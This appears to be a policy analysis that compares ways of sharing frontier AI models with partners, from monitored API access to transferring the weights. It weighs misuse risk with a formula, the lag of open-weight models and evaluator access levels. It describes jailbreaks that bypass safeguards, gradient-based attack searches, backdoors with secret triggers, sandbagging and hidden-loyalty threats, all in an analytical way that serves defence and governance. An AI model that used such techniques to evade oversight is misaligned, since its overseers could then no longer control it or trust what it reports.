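| 70 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 405 GB | 203 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 32 |

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and long hacking sessions produce a lot of text. But the trillion-parameter model would probably fit on one standard server with eight H100s, which would cost $24 an hour to rent, assuming $3 per processor. If the stolen model worked as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra did in its quickest run, one attack on a network like Zero Energy would cost about $127. The five-trillion-parameter model would need four such servers and cost about $500 per attack.

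The need for hardware therefore stops people who have only a laptop, but not a criminal group that expects to earn more than a few hundred dollars from an attack. It limits the scale of misuse more than it prevents misuse, because a group with one rented server can run only a limited number of attacks at once. To attack thousands of organisations in the same week, the group would need many more processors, and a cloud company might ask what they were for. A state with its own data centres would already have the processors and would not have to explain their use to a cloud company.

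The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* agrees that the need for computing power and expertise concentrates the risk from the largest models among well-resourced groups, but warns that one capable group can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. A thief could also sell access through a website, so customers wouldn't need the hardware to run the model.

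Running a frontier model also takes specialised software, which a thief with only the weights would have to write or adapt. A copy stolen from a partner is easier to use, because the partner also needs working software and the thief can take both. A developer can reduce the risk slightly by keeping the weights and the software on separate machines with different administrators.

### Contracts, trade secrets and export controls

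A contract can forbid the partner from copying the weights, removing the refusals or letting outsiders use the model. It can also require the partner to report a leak immediately and pay for the damage, much as OpenAI's cyber terms do for intrusions into an account. But the developer can no longer see how the partner uses the model, so it may not find out about a breach until the weights appear online. A rogue employee also has too little money to pay for the harm a leaked frontier model could do.

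The terms also become less effective as a model spreads. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that people who modify a model and upload the result don't reliably preserve the original restrictions on its use. Both examples concern models that anyone can download. A contract with one partner is easier to enforce because the developer knows whom to sue, but it doesn't bind a stranger who gets the file later.

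Trade-secret law also covers people with whom the developer has no contract. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue anyone who knowingly obtains or uses its secrets improperly, and a court can order them to stop and to pay damages. Theft can also be a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so a developer that shares weights needs confidentiality agreements and some control over how its partners store them.

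This protection is weakest after a public leak. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a court may find that they are no longer secret, and suing each person would be hopeless anyway. The developer can still pursue the person who leaked them. It may also send copyright notices to websites, as Meta did, although it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program, not a person, produces them. None of these laws has much effect on a foreign intelligence service or a criminal in a country that won't cooperate.

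Export controls can stop a transfer before it happens. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could qualify for an exception. A US developer could therefore have sent weights to many British partners without a licence but would have needed one for most partners in India.

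The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. Critics had objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. Its withdrawal removed the only US licensing requirement written specifically for model weights, though more general export laws still restrict dealings with embargoed countries and support for foreign weapons programmes.

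In June 2026, the government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without such a rule. Anthropic could comply by switching off the hosted models. If it had already sent the weights to a partner abroad, it could have asked the partner to delete them, but it could not have checked that no copy remained.

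## Comparing the four: how long misuse can last and whether it can be stopped

The table shows what a developer can still do under each form of access once a partner has started using the model.

| | Monitor | Restrict | Update | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API access | Yes, though zero data retention hides the history | Yes, with classifiers, tiers and account limits | At any time, for every user at once | By suspending the account, though answers already given remain |
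| Fine-tuning access | Yes, including the training data | Yes, but training can remove the model's own refusals | Classifiers at any time; a tuned model needs retraining | By suspending the account and deleting the tuned model |
| On-premises deployment | Only through logs that the partner passes on | Only through trained refusals and protections built in beforehand | Only if the partner installs the new version | By contract, or when a built-in lease expires |
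| Weight transfer | No | Only by contract | Only if the partner chooses to replace its copy | No |

Restricting and updating reduce how much harmful work a misuser gets out of the model. Monitoring and revoking reduce how long the misuse lasts, which is the time the developer needs to notice it plus the time needed to end it. A developer that can revoke access but can't monitor use may never find out about misuse that it could stop.

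### A worked example

A simple formula combines these effects. It is only illustrative, because nobody has measured most of its inputs.

added risk = p × (1 − s) × T × h

Here p is the chance that a hostile user gets to use the model through the partner in a given year, and s is the share of harmful work that the safeguards block. T is the number of days the misuse lasts, and h is the harm per day beyond what public models already allow. T can't exceed L, the number of days until freely available models match the shared one, because the misuser could then download an equivalent.

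The example sets L at 240 days and keeps p at 5% for every form, so that only the form of access makes a difference. For both hosted forms, T is 14 days, the time between the start of the Mythos Preview intrusion and the news report that exposed it. For on-premises deployment, T is 120 days, which is between a 90-day lease and the 180 days that the Department of War gave its offices to remove Claude. The values of s are guesses, but their order follows the evidence. Good classifiers stop most harmful requests, and fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, which back up the classifiers. An installed model may have little protection except its refusals, and someone who holds the weights can remove those for a few dollars.

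| Form of access | s | T in days | Added risk | If L is 30 days | Ten partners, L = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API access | 0.9 | 14 | 0.07h | 0.07h | 0.56h |
| Fine-tuning access | 0.6 | 14 | 0.28h | 0.28h | 2.2h |
| On-premises deployment | 0.3 | 120 | 4.2h | 1.05h | 34h |
| Weight transfer | 0 | 240 | 12h | 1.5h | 96h |

If safeguards block 90% of harmful work done through an API, one weight transfer adds about 170 times as much risk as one API account. Under that assumption, giving API access to all of the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing would add about 14h of risk, not much more than sending the weights to a single partner. Glasswing's members didn't have those safeguards, however. If nothing is blocked, an API account adds 0.7h, and 17 accounts add as much risk as one weight transfer.

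A recipient of the weights would have to be much more secure to make up for the difference. To match the API's 0.07h, it would need a p of about 0.03% a year, or one chance in 3,400 instead of one in 20. If 20 of its employees could copy the weights and outsiders posed no threat, each employee's chance of leaking them in a year could be no more than about one in 69,000, and no vetting process can establish that about a person.

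The largest increase in added risk between neighbouring forms of access, a factor of 15, comes when the model leaves the developer's servers. Moving from on-premises deployment to weight transfer raises the risk by less than a factor of three. But the risk of on-premises deployment depends heavily on the safeguards the developer builds in. It is about 0.1h, close to that of the API, if the partner cannot break into the protected hardware, the classifiers inside it block 90% of harmful work, and T is 21 days (14 for the developer to notice misuse and seven for the lease to run out). If the partner can break into the hardware, the added risk rises towards 12h.

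With ten partners, the chance that at least one fails in a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The last column uses this chance instead of 5%. This works for weight transfer, because a second leak of the same file adds little to the first. It slightly understates the risk of the hosted forms, where intruders in two accounts can do separate harm.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes one hostile user, but many people can use a leaked file. If 50 criminal groups downloaded the weights, the harm per day could be many times higher than from one intruder in one account. Assuming an equal p also makes weight transfer look safer than it is, because thieves will try harder to steal a copy they can keep than a login that may stop working next week.

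Permanent outputs have the opposite effect, because a software flaw that an intruder has found stays useful after T has ended. The gap between writing a fix and installing it has also become dangerous. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working exploits. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the group did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

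The 40% figure also assumes that partners fail independently. If all ten used the same contractor to manage their logins, one intrusion at the contractor could expose all of them. The chance of any failure in a year would then be closer to 5%, but a failure would compromise all ten partners at once. The safeguards can also fail together, because a new jailbreak lowers s for every partner on the same day.

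None of this changes the basic order of risk. With equal p and a single hostile user, API access would be as risky as weight transfer only if that user faced no safeguards and went undetected until open-weight models had caught up.

The harm per day, h, cancels out when we compare forms of access, but it determines how serious 12h is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later argued that an accidental release of its weights would have sped up a trend of rising attacks without changing the kind of risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable.

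A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. A few weeks without visible harm is weak evidence, because victims may take months to discover a careful intrusion. Lambert's argument is also about cyberattacks, so it doesn't help estimate h for biological weapons.

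The harm per day probably changes over time too. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and a later thief can't use the ones they fixed. An intrusion in the first two weeks of a restricted release may therefore do more harm per day than one six months later, which would make the hosted forms slightly worse than they look in the table.

### How far behind open-weight models are

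Several organisations have estimated L by checking which older closed model a new open-weight model resembles. Epoch AI put the average lag in overall ability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in May was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

On cyber tasks the lag is longer, at four to seven months. That estimate, cited earlier, comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI considers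 the simulated attack weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on cyber, but it rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Four months later, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

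Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look more capable than it is. If open-weight developers do this more than others, the private figure is more accurate.

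The 240 days in the worked example therefore match the lower end of the private-benchmark estimate and exceed all the recent cyber estimates. With a lag of four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days), the added risk of a weight transfer would fall from 12h to between 6h and 10.5h. The figures for the other three forms of access would stay the same.

These are also averages from the past, and a single large advance could break the pattern. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 had done so, since it too could build complete exploits without human help. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 163 days after Mythos Preview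 was announced. Someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day it was announced would therefore have had an advantage over everyone else for at most about five months.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities would soon spread. But Epoch AI has no such stake, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives a similar date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote there on October 23 that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier, which points to late March or April.

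Once an open-weight model has caught up, its safeguards do little to limit misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either of the Claude models that GLM-5.2 resembled.

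### Why a long lead makes irreversible decisions costly

In the table, cutting L from 240 days to 30 reduces the added risk of a weight transfer from 12h to 1.5h, while the added risk of API access stays at 0.07h. A recipient of the weights would then need a p of about 0.23% to match the API, which is still strict but eight times as high as the p needed at 240 days.

This understates the effect of the lead, because the formula treats every leak as if it happened on the day of the transfer. A 5% yearly chance, spread evenly over the year, gives about a 3.3% chance of a leak within 240 days. The average leak comes halfway through that period and leaves 120 days of lead, so the added risk is about 3.9h. With a lead of 30 days, the chance is about 0.4% and the average leak leaves 15 days, so the added risk is about 0.06h. Making the lead eight times as long therefore makes the transfer 64 times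 as risky, because a leak has more time to happen and does harm for longer. API access becomes only about ten times as risky, because the developer ends the misuse after two weeks however long the lead is.

The developer may also learn something about the model itself. Imagine that a partner's defensive work is worth 1 point a day, and that there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that testers missed. If it does, access causes 20 points of expected harm a day, and the developer finds out on day 30. With API access and a lead of 240 days, the expected result is:

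0.9 × 240 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 × (1 − 20) = 216 − 57 = +159 points

After a weight transfer, the developer learns the same thing on the same day but can't act on it:

0.9 × 240 × 1 + 0.1 × 240 × (1 − 20) = 216 − 456 = −240 points

Sharing the same model with the same partner is therefore a good decision in one case and a bad one in the other. The 399-point difference is what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to change a decision after learning more. If the lead were 30 days, the option would be worth nothing here, because the discovery would come just as everyone else got an equivalent model.

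A developer that is unsure about a powerful new model therefore has reason to start with API access, because it can send the weights later but can't undo a weight transfer. This argument weakens as the developer expects to learn less from further use. Once a model has been in public use for a year, most of the surprises have already come out, and open-weight models have probably caught up with it.

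Z.ai followed this order with GLM-5.3. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-wrote, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, Z.ai then broadened access and added an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Yet Fasano and colleagues could get past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. Delaying the release of weights, which is irreversible, gives a developer time to find such problems, but it reduces risk only if the developer is willing to fix them or withhold the weights.

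### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The most systematic published comparison of access types is the Access–Risk Matrix in the RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues. They developed it in three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project.

The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each kind of risk. High means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means it helps considerably but isn't the main mechanism, and low means it contributes indirectly or only a little. A dash means the combination is rated not applicable.

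| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals | Access to the servers that run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Manipulation of the model | – | – | High | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Use in real attacks | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
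| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | – | High | High |

The overall pattern resembles the worked example. Hurel and colleagues put queries among the least risky types of access and describe server access as the hardest to detect and revoke. Server access would therefore have a large T in the formula.

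But the ratings don't rise steadily from one column to the next. Query access rates higher for jailbreaks than read access to the model's internals, because a jailbreak works by sending the model text. Read access rates higher for theft than write access, because a thief has to read the weights to copy them. The matrix also covers access to the tools and outside systems connected to a model, which an evaluator may receive along with ordinary query access. It rates the risk of this access outlasting its purpose as high, because someone could hide a backdoor in one of the tools. An evaluator with query access and a badly secured tool may therefore leave a more lasting opening than one who can inspect the weights in a sealed room.

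A high rating describes how an attack works, not how much damage it does. Jailbreaking through queries and theft through read access both rate high, but a developer can close a jailbreaker's account and can't retrieve a stolen file, so counting the high ratings in each column would be misleading. The formula adds time, which the ratings leave out, but it represents all the routes to misuse with a single p. A developer could use the matrix to decide which routes to guard and the formula to consider how long a failure would last.

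The columns also don't correspond exactly to the four forms of access. The matrix covers only companies and independent researchers who evaluate closed models, so it leaves out government testers and ordinary customers. An evaluator who reads the weights inside the developer's secure environment has much less access than a partner who receives the file. Weight transfer lets the partner read and change the model and control the servers, and the developer can no longer end any of this.

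### When the baseline keeps moving

Because h and L both depend on what people can already download, a competitor's careless release makes a developer's own sharing look safer. If an open-weight model only 30 days behind appeared tomorrow, the figure for a weight transfer would fall from 12h to 1.5h, even though the developer had not improved its security.

Over several rounds, this leads to the "boiling frog" effect that Williams and colleagues feared. Suppose eight developers in turn each hand over a model 10% more dangerous than the best one freely available, and each model leaks. The freely available models end up 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times as dangerous as at the start, even though each developer can truthfully report that it added only 10%.

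The marginal figure correctly measures something narrower, the risk added by sharing a particular model. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, refusing to share one with a security firm prevents almost no harm and deprives the firm of a tool. A developer that ignored what was already available would keep restricting old models long after the restrictions had stopped protecting anyone. The marginal figure doesn't show whether the total risk has become too high, so somebody has to measure that separately.

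The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capabilities calls for a different release threshold. In the example of the eight developers, the last developer would find an increase of about 114% instead of 10% if it compared its model with those available at the start. The framework also proposes that developers set red lines, which are outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other companies have released, and judge how close a model comes to them partly by how well society could withstand the harm. An unacceptable model might therefore become acceptable once hospitals and banks had repaired their software.

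This works better inside one company than across an industry. No single developer caused most of the 114%, so each has a reason to leave the problem to the others, and Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 raised the baseline for everyone. In a partner programme, one developer makes all the access decisions and can limit their combined risk. With the figures from the worked example, a yearly limit of 5h would allow 71 API partners, or one on-premises deployment and 11 API partners, but no weight transfer. If a competitor's release then cut L to 30 days, the same limit would allow three weight transfers. The developer should approve them only after also checking the total against its red lines, because the competitor's release would have made the world more dangerous even though it made each transfer seem to add less risk.

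## Why partners ask for deeper access, and what refusing it costs

Giving every partner a monitored API account and nothing more would keep misuse risk low, but it has drawbacks. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, and some organisations can't send their data to another company's servers. The developer could also cut off an honest partner, using the same control that lets it cut off an intruder.

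### What evaluators miss when they can only ask questions

Developers invite outside evaluators partly to guard against blind spots, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* explains. Most evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the result. Grey-box access provides some of this information. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors more than black-box access.

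An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests. If a model refuses all 10,000 harmful requests in a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 300 failures in a million requests. Even that limit applies only to requests like the ones tested, so it doesn't cover a backdoor activated by a secret phrase that the evaluator has no reason to type.

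With gradients, an evaluator can search for failures systematically. A program calculates which changes to a request would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, makes them, and repeats. This works well even with text, though it is harder than with images because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel can, only replaced with another word. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones. Evaluators can therefore get some of the benefit of gradients without seeing inside the closed model.

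A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, can provide evidence that its answers can't. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An evaluator who can only query the model can only collect examples of it agreeing or not agreeing. Access to activations also lets the evaluator train a classifier to detect from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier might also fail because it is a poor one.

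Evaluators also benefit from information about how the developer built the model, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Finding the right fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, and an evaluator who gets the developer's code can skip that work. Evaluators can also find problems directly in the training data. Researchers who inspected widely used public datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked.

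Nobody has measured how many dangers evaluators of frontier models miss because they lack deeper access. The evidence for white-box methods comes mainly from open models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, reports that outside evaluators had not tried these methods on closed models as of January 2026. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests also have an advantage, because they show how the system would behave in practice. An evaluator who alters activations may find a failure that no real request could cause.

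Lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as lack of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they would have little use for gradients.

The earlier example of a partner whose defensive work is worth 1 point a day illustrates how much a better evaluation could help. It assumed a 10% chance that testers had missed a dangerous ability. If deeper access let them catch half of those cases before the partner got the model, the expected result would rise from +159 to about +188 points with API access, and from −240 to −12 with a weight transfer. The gain is about eight times as large for the weight transfer because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Developers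 therefore have the most reason to give evaluators deep access before they hand over or publish weights.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can test | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions of the model, including one without refusal training; the model's raw reasoning; the ability to switch classifiers off; basic facts about training and safeguards | Whether refusals hide a dangerous ability, how much the classifiers help, and whether there are obvious weaknesses | Minor updates and low-risk models |
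| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each token, control over how the model picks tokens, the classifiers' responses, details of the developer's own tests | Abilities that extra training brings out, rare answers, and gaps in the safeguards | Models that are much more capable than their predecessors |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training goal, the classifiers themselves, full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | Hidden behaviour, deliberate underperformance in tests, and whether the developer's safety claims are true | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

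AL2 can save evaluators work by giving them token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With AL2, the evaluator can supply the answer, get the probability of each of its tokens in one pass through the model, and multiply them to find how likely the model is to give that answer.

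None of the levels requires the evaluator to hold a copy of the weights. AL1 is monitored API access with the safeguards turned down, and AL2 adds fine-tuning access. Even AL3 can run on the developer's servers. The evaluators therefore have a strong case for richer access to a hosted model but a weak one for weight transfer.

Much of the misuse risk is already present at AL1. Charnock and colleagues recognise that a rogue employee who wants help with a cyberattack needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Such an employee has little use for gradients. The higher levels mainly add the risk that somebody leaks trade secrets, learns how to get around the classifiers or reconstructs parts of the model. A developer that already trusts an evaluator with an unguarded version should therefore be less hesitant to share token probabilities than the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" suggest.

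In January, Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Parts of it already existed, since OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, classifier scores and known vulnerabilities. But three months later, the Discord group used a contractor's login to reach Mythos Preview. The group would have been more dangerous if that login had also given access to a version without refusals, so the case for AL2 depends on developers limiting what each evaluator's login can access.

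### Secret data and a service that stays on

Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store a partner's requests, but the requests still have to reach its servers. A bank or ministry may have rules that forbid this, however carefully the developer handles the data. If the developer refuses to install the model on the organisation's own machines, the organisation has to do without it or run an open-weight model instead. For cyber work, open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. The developer also learns nothing about how the organisation uses the open-weight model.

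Continuity matters most when a partner can't pause its work. A hospital using Fable 5 to investigate a break-in would have lost access to the model in the June shutdown, while attackers with open-weight models could have carried on. The Pentagon dispute showed that even a government with the model on its own systems may fear its supplier. A foreign government using a hosted American model has more reason to worry, because the US government can order a shutdown that the developer doesn't want.

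Companies also ask for fine-tuning because the standard model works poorly for them. Kembery and colleagues give the example of languages with little training text. If a developer doesn't let anyone improve the model for such a language, this mainly hurts the people who speak it. A partner working on the language needs the model trained on its own data but doesn't necessarily need the weights.

### When one company can watch and exclude everyone else

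If every partner depends on an API, the developer can see how they use the model, as far as their contracts allow, and decide which of them keep access. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access could centralise decisions about advanced AI, lead to abuses of regulatory power, and delay safety research while models are still relatively safe to study.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these people can refuse. AI systems that replaced them would remove that check. If a few executives or officials also had exclusive access to systems better than the best human experts at hacking or designing weapons, they could seize control of military robots or build their own. Perhaps no one outside the group would understand the technology well enough to notice in time.

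The scenario Davidson and colleagues described in April 2025 assumes systems far more capable than those available then, and they don't estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. But the concern about exclusive access doesn't depend on the whole scenario. If only one company had a model like Mythos Preview, that company could find flaws in its rivals' or its government's software, and nobody else would have an equally good tool for finding them first.

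Davidson and colleagues recommend different sharing for different abilities:

- Several government bodies should oversee military abilities, which developers shouldn't share widely.
- Defenders of critical systems should get cyber abilities before anyone else, and several parties should monitor them so that nobody secretly exploits a flaw instead of fixing it.
- Employees and auditors should have access to abilities for AI research, so that no one can build a secret loyalty into a model that others can't detect.
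- Most people should have access to abilities for planning and strategy. If these are too dangerous to publish, the developer should still share them with auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

Project Glasswing followed part of this advice by giving defenders early access. But Anthropic did the monitoring with its own classifiers, so the programme relied on the company to oversee both its partners and itself.

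Neither paper recommends sharing weights as the general remedy. Kembery and colleagues want developers to test how each form of access changes a model's risks, and to build reversible interfaces, such as fine-tuning APIs, that support more uses. Davidson and colleagues want several trusted organisations to have access to dangerous abilities under shared monitoring. They also ask for strong security against unauthorised use of models without guardrails. That security would be hard to maintain if many organisations held copies of the models.

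Their argument even counts against some weight transfers, because moving a model from one company to one government only changes who has exclusive control. A ministry with the only unmonitored copy of a powerful model could retrain it to obey the minister. On-premises deployment carries a similar risk if nobody outside the ministry can read the logs.

Hosted access can fail as a check on the developer, because an executive planning to abuse a model could first suspend the auditors' accounts. One remedy would be to require several people, including someone outside the company, to approve any suspension of an auditor. Another is to keep several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one developer and that, if a country ever merges its AI development into one project, several organisations sell access.

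Adding watchdogs also adds accounts that intruders can target, but a developer could afford many more hosted watchdogs than watchdogs with their own copies.

### Deeper access without an uncontrolled copy

A research API lets an evaluator run analyses on the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the evaluator can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. Withholding the weight file isn't enough to prevent copying. A layer of the model multiplies its input, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce y = Wx. Someone who can see x and y for enough different texts can solve for W. If W has 4,096 columns, 4,096 independent examples are enough.

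The developer can round the numbers, limit how many the evaluator sees, or return only the result of an analysis, such as whether a classifier could detect users' politics. Each restriction also blocks some legitimate research. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a request and someone settles the dispute. They consider it an open problem to design an API that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

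Evaluators can also send their code to the model. The developer gives them a mock model and mock data, which they can inspect freely and use to write and debug their tests. The developer then runs the finished code on the real model and returns the results. This works well for tests that evaluators can plan in advance, but less well for exploring, because each new question raised by a surprising result needs another round. Evaluators also have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model. Trusted execution environments could help prove this, but Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools must become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

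Evaluators can use white-box tools freely in a secure room at the developer's facility, where it is much harder for them to take the weights away. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear sites. But travel and supervision are expensive, and evaluators who work in the developer's building on its computers may find it harder to stay independent. The arrangement also does little for partners that want to use the model in their own business, since a company can hardly move its daily operations there.

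*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to documents. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive ones on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, while an AI system summarises anything too sensitive to show even them. The summary is useful only if the auditors can trust the system that wrote it. The paper defines four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

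Any of these arrangements can have a time limit, but other researchers may need the same version of the model later to check a result, and the developer may have replaced it by then. The developer could keep old versions and reopen access for another limited period.

Together these methods could meet most of what evaluators ask for. Organisations with secret data need the model to run where the data is, which a trusted execution environment on their own premises can provide if its hardware withstands attack. Uninterrupted service is harder to reconcile with safety, because the developer needs to be able to cut off anyone who misuses the model, and the partner fears being cut off unfairly. A contract could require notice before an ordinary suspension and let an independent person review urgent ones. These terms would protect the partner from a developer acting in bad faith, but not from a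 government order.

### Rules for choosing

Most access decisions still depend on private negotiation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant auditors access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that each developer publish a Responsible Access Policy. Under this policy, the developer would at least test what the model can do under each form of access, assess the risks of each category of user, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access. Before giving the security firm fine-tuning access, for example, the developer would measure how much fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals and how well such firms protect their accounts.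 It would also state which findings would lead it to revoke the firm's access.

Kembery and Reed suggest a long trial on a closely monitored API if the evidence is unclear, and they urge particular caution about access that the developer can't take back. They leave the thresholds to the companies, though, and recognise that a company may gain customers by offering a risky form of access. They also warn that a badly executed policy could reduce support for legislation without making access safer.

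The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI imposes more specific duties. Signing is voluntary, but EU regulators presume that signatories who follow the code comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive. The code's safety and security chapter, published in *AI Act Documents*, requires independent outside evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks. A developer can skip them if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator.

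Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning of both versions. It may provide this access through an API, on-premises access, hardware it supplies or a public download.

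Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1, with AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as something more innovative, but they admit others may interpret it differently. The Code also tells developers to weigh the security risks of deeper access and to choose evaluators with proper security procedures.

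The Code gives evaluators some protection against the developer. During outside evaluations, the developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test requests or the model's answers without permission, so it can't secretly train the model to pass. But this means the developer may be unable to investigate misuse by a rogue employee at the evaluator. For tests after release, the developer may analyse results to reduce systemic risk but may not train on them without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

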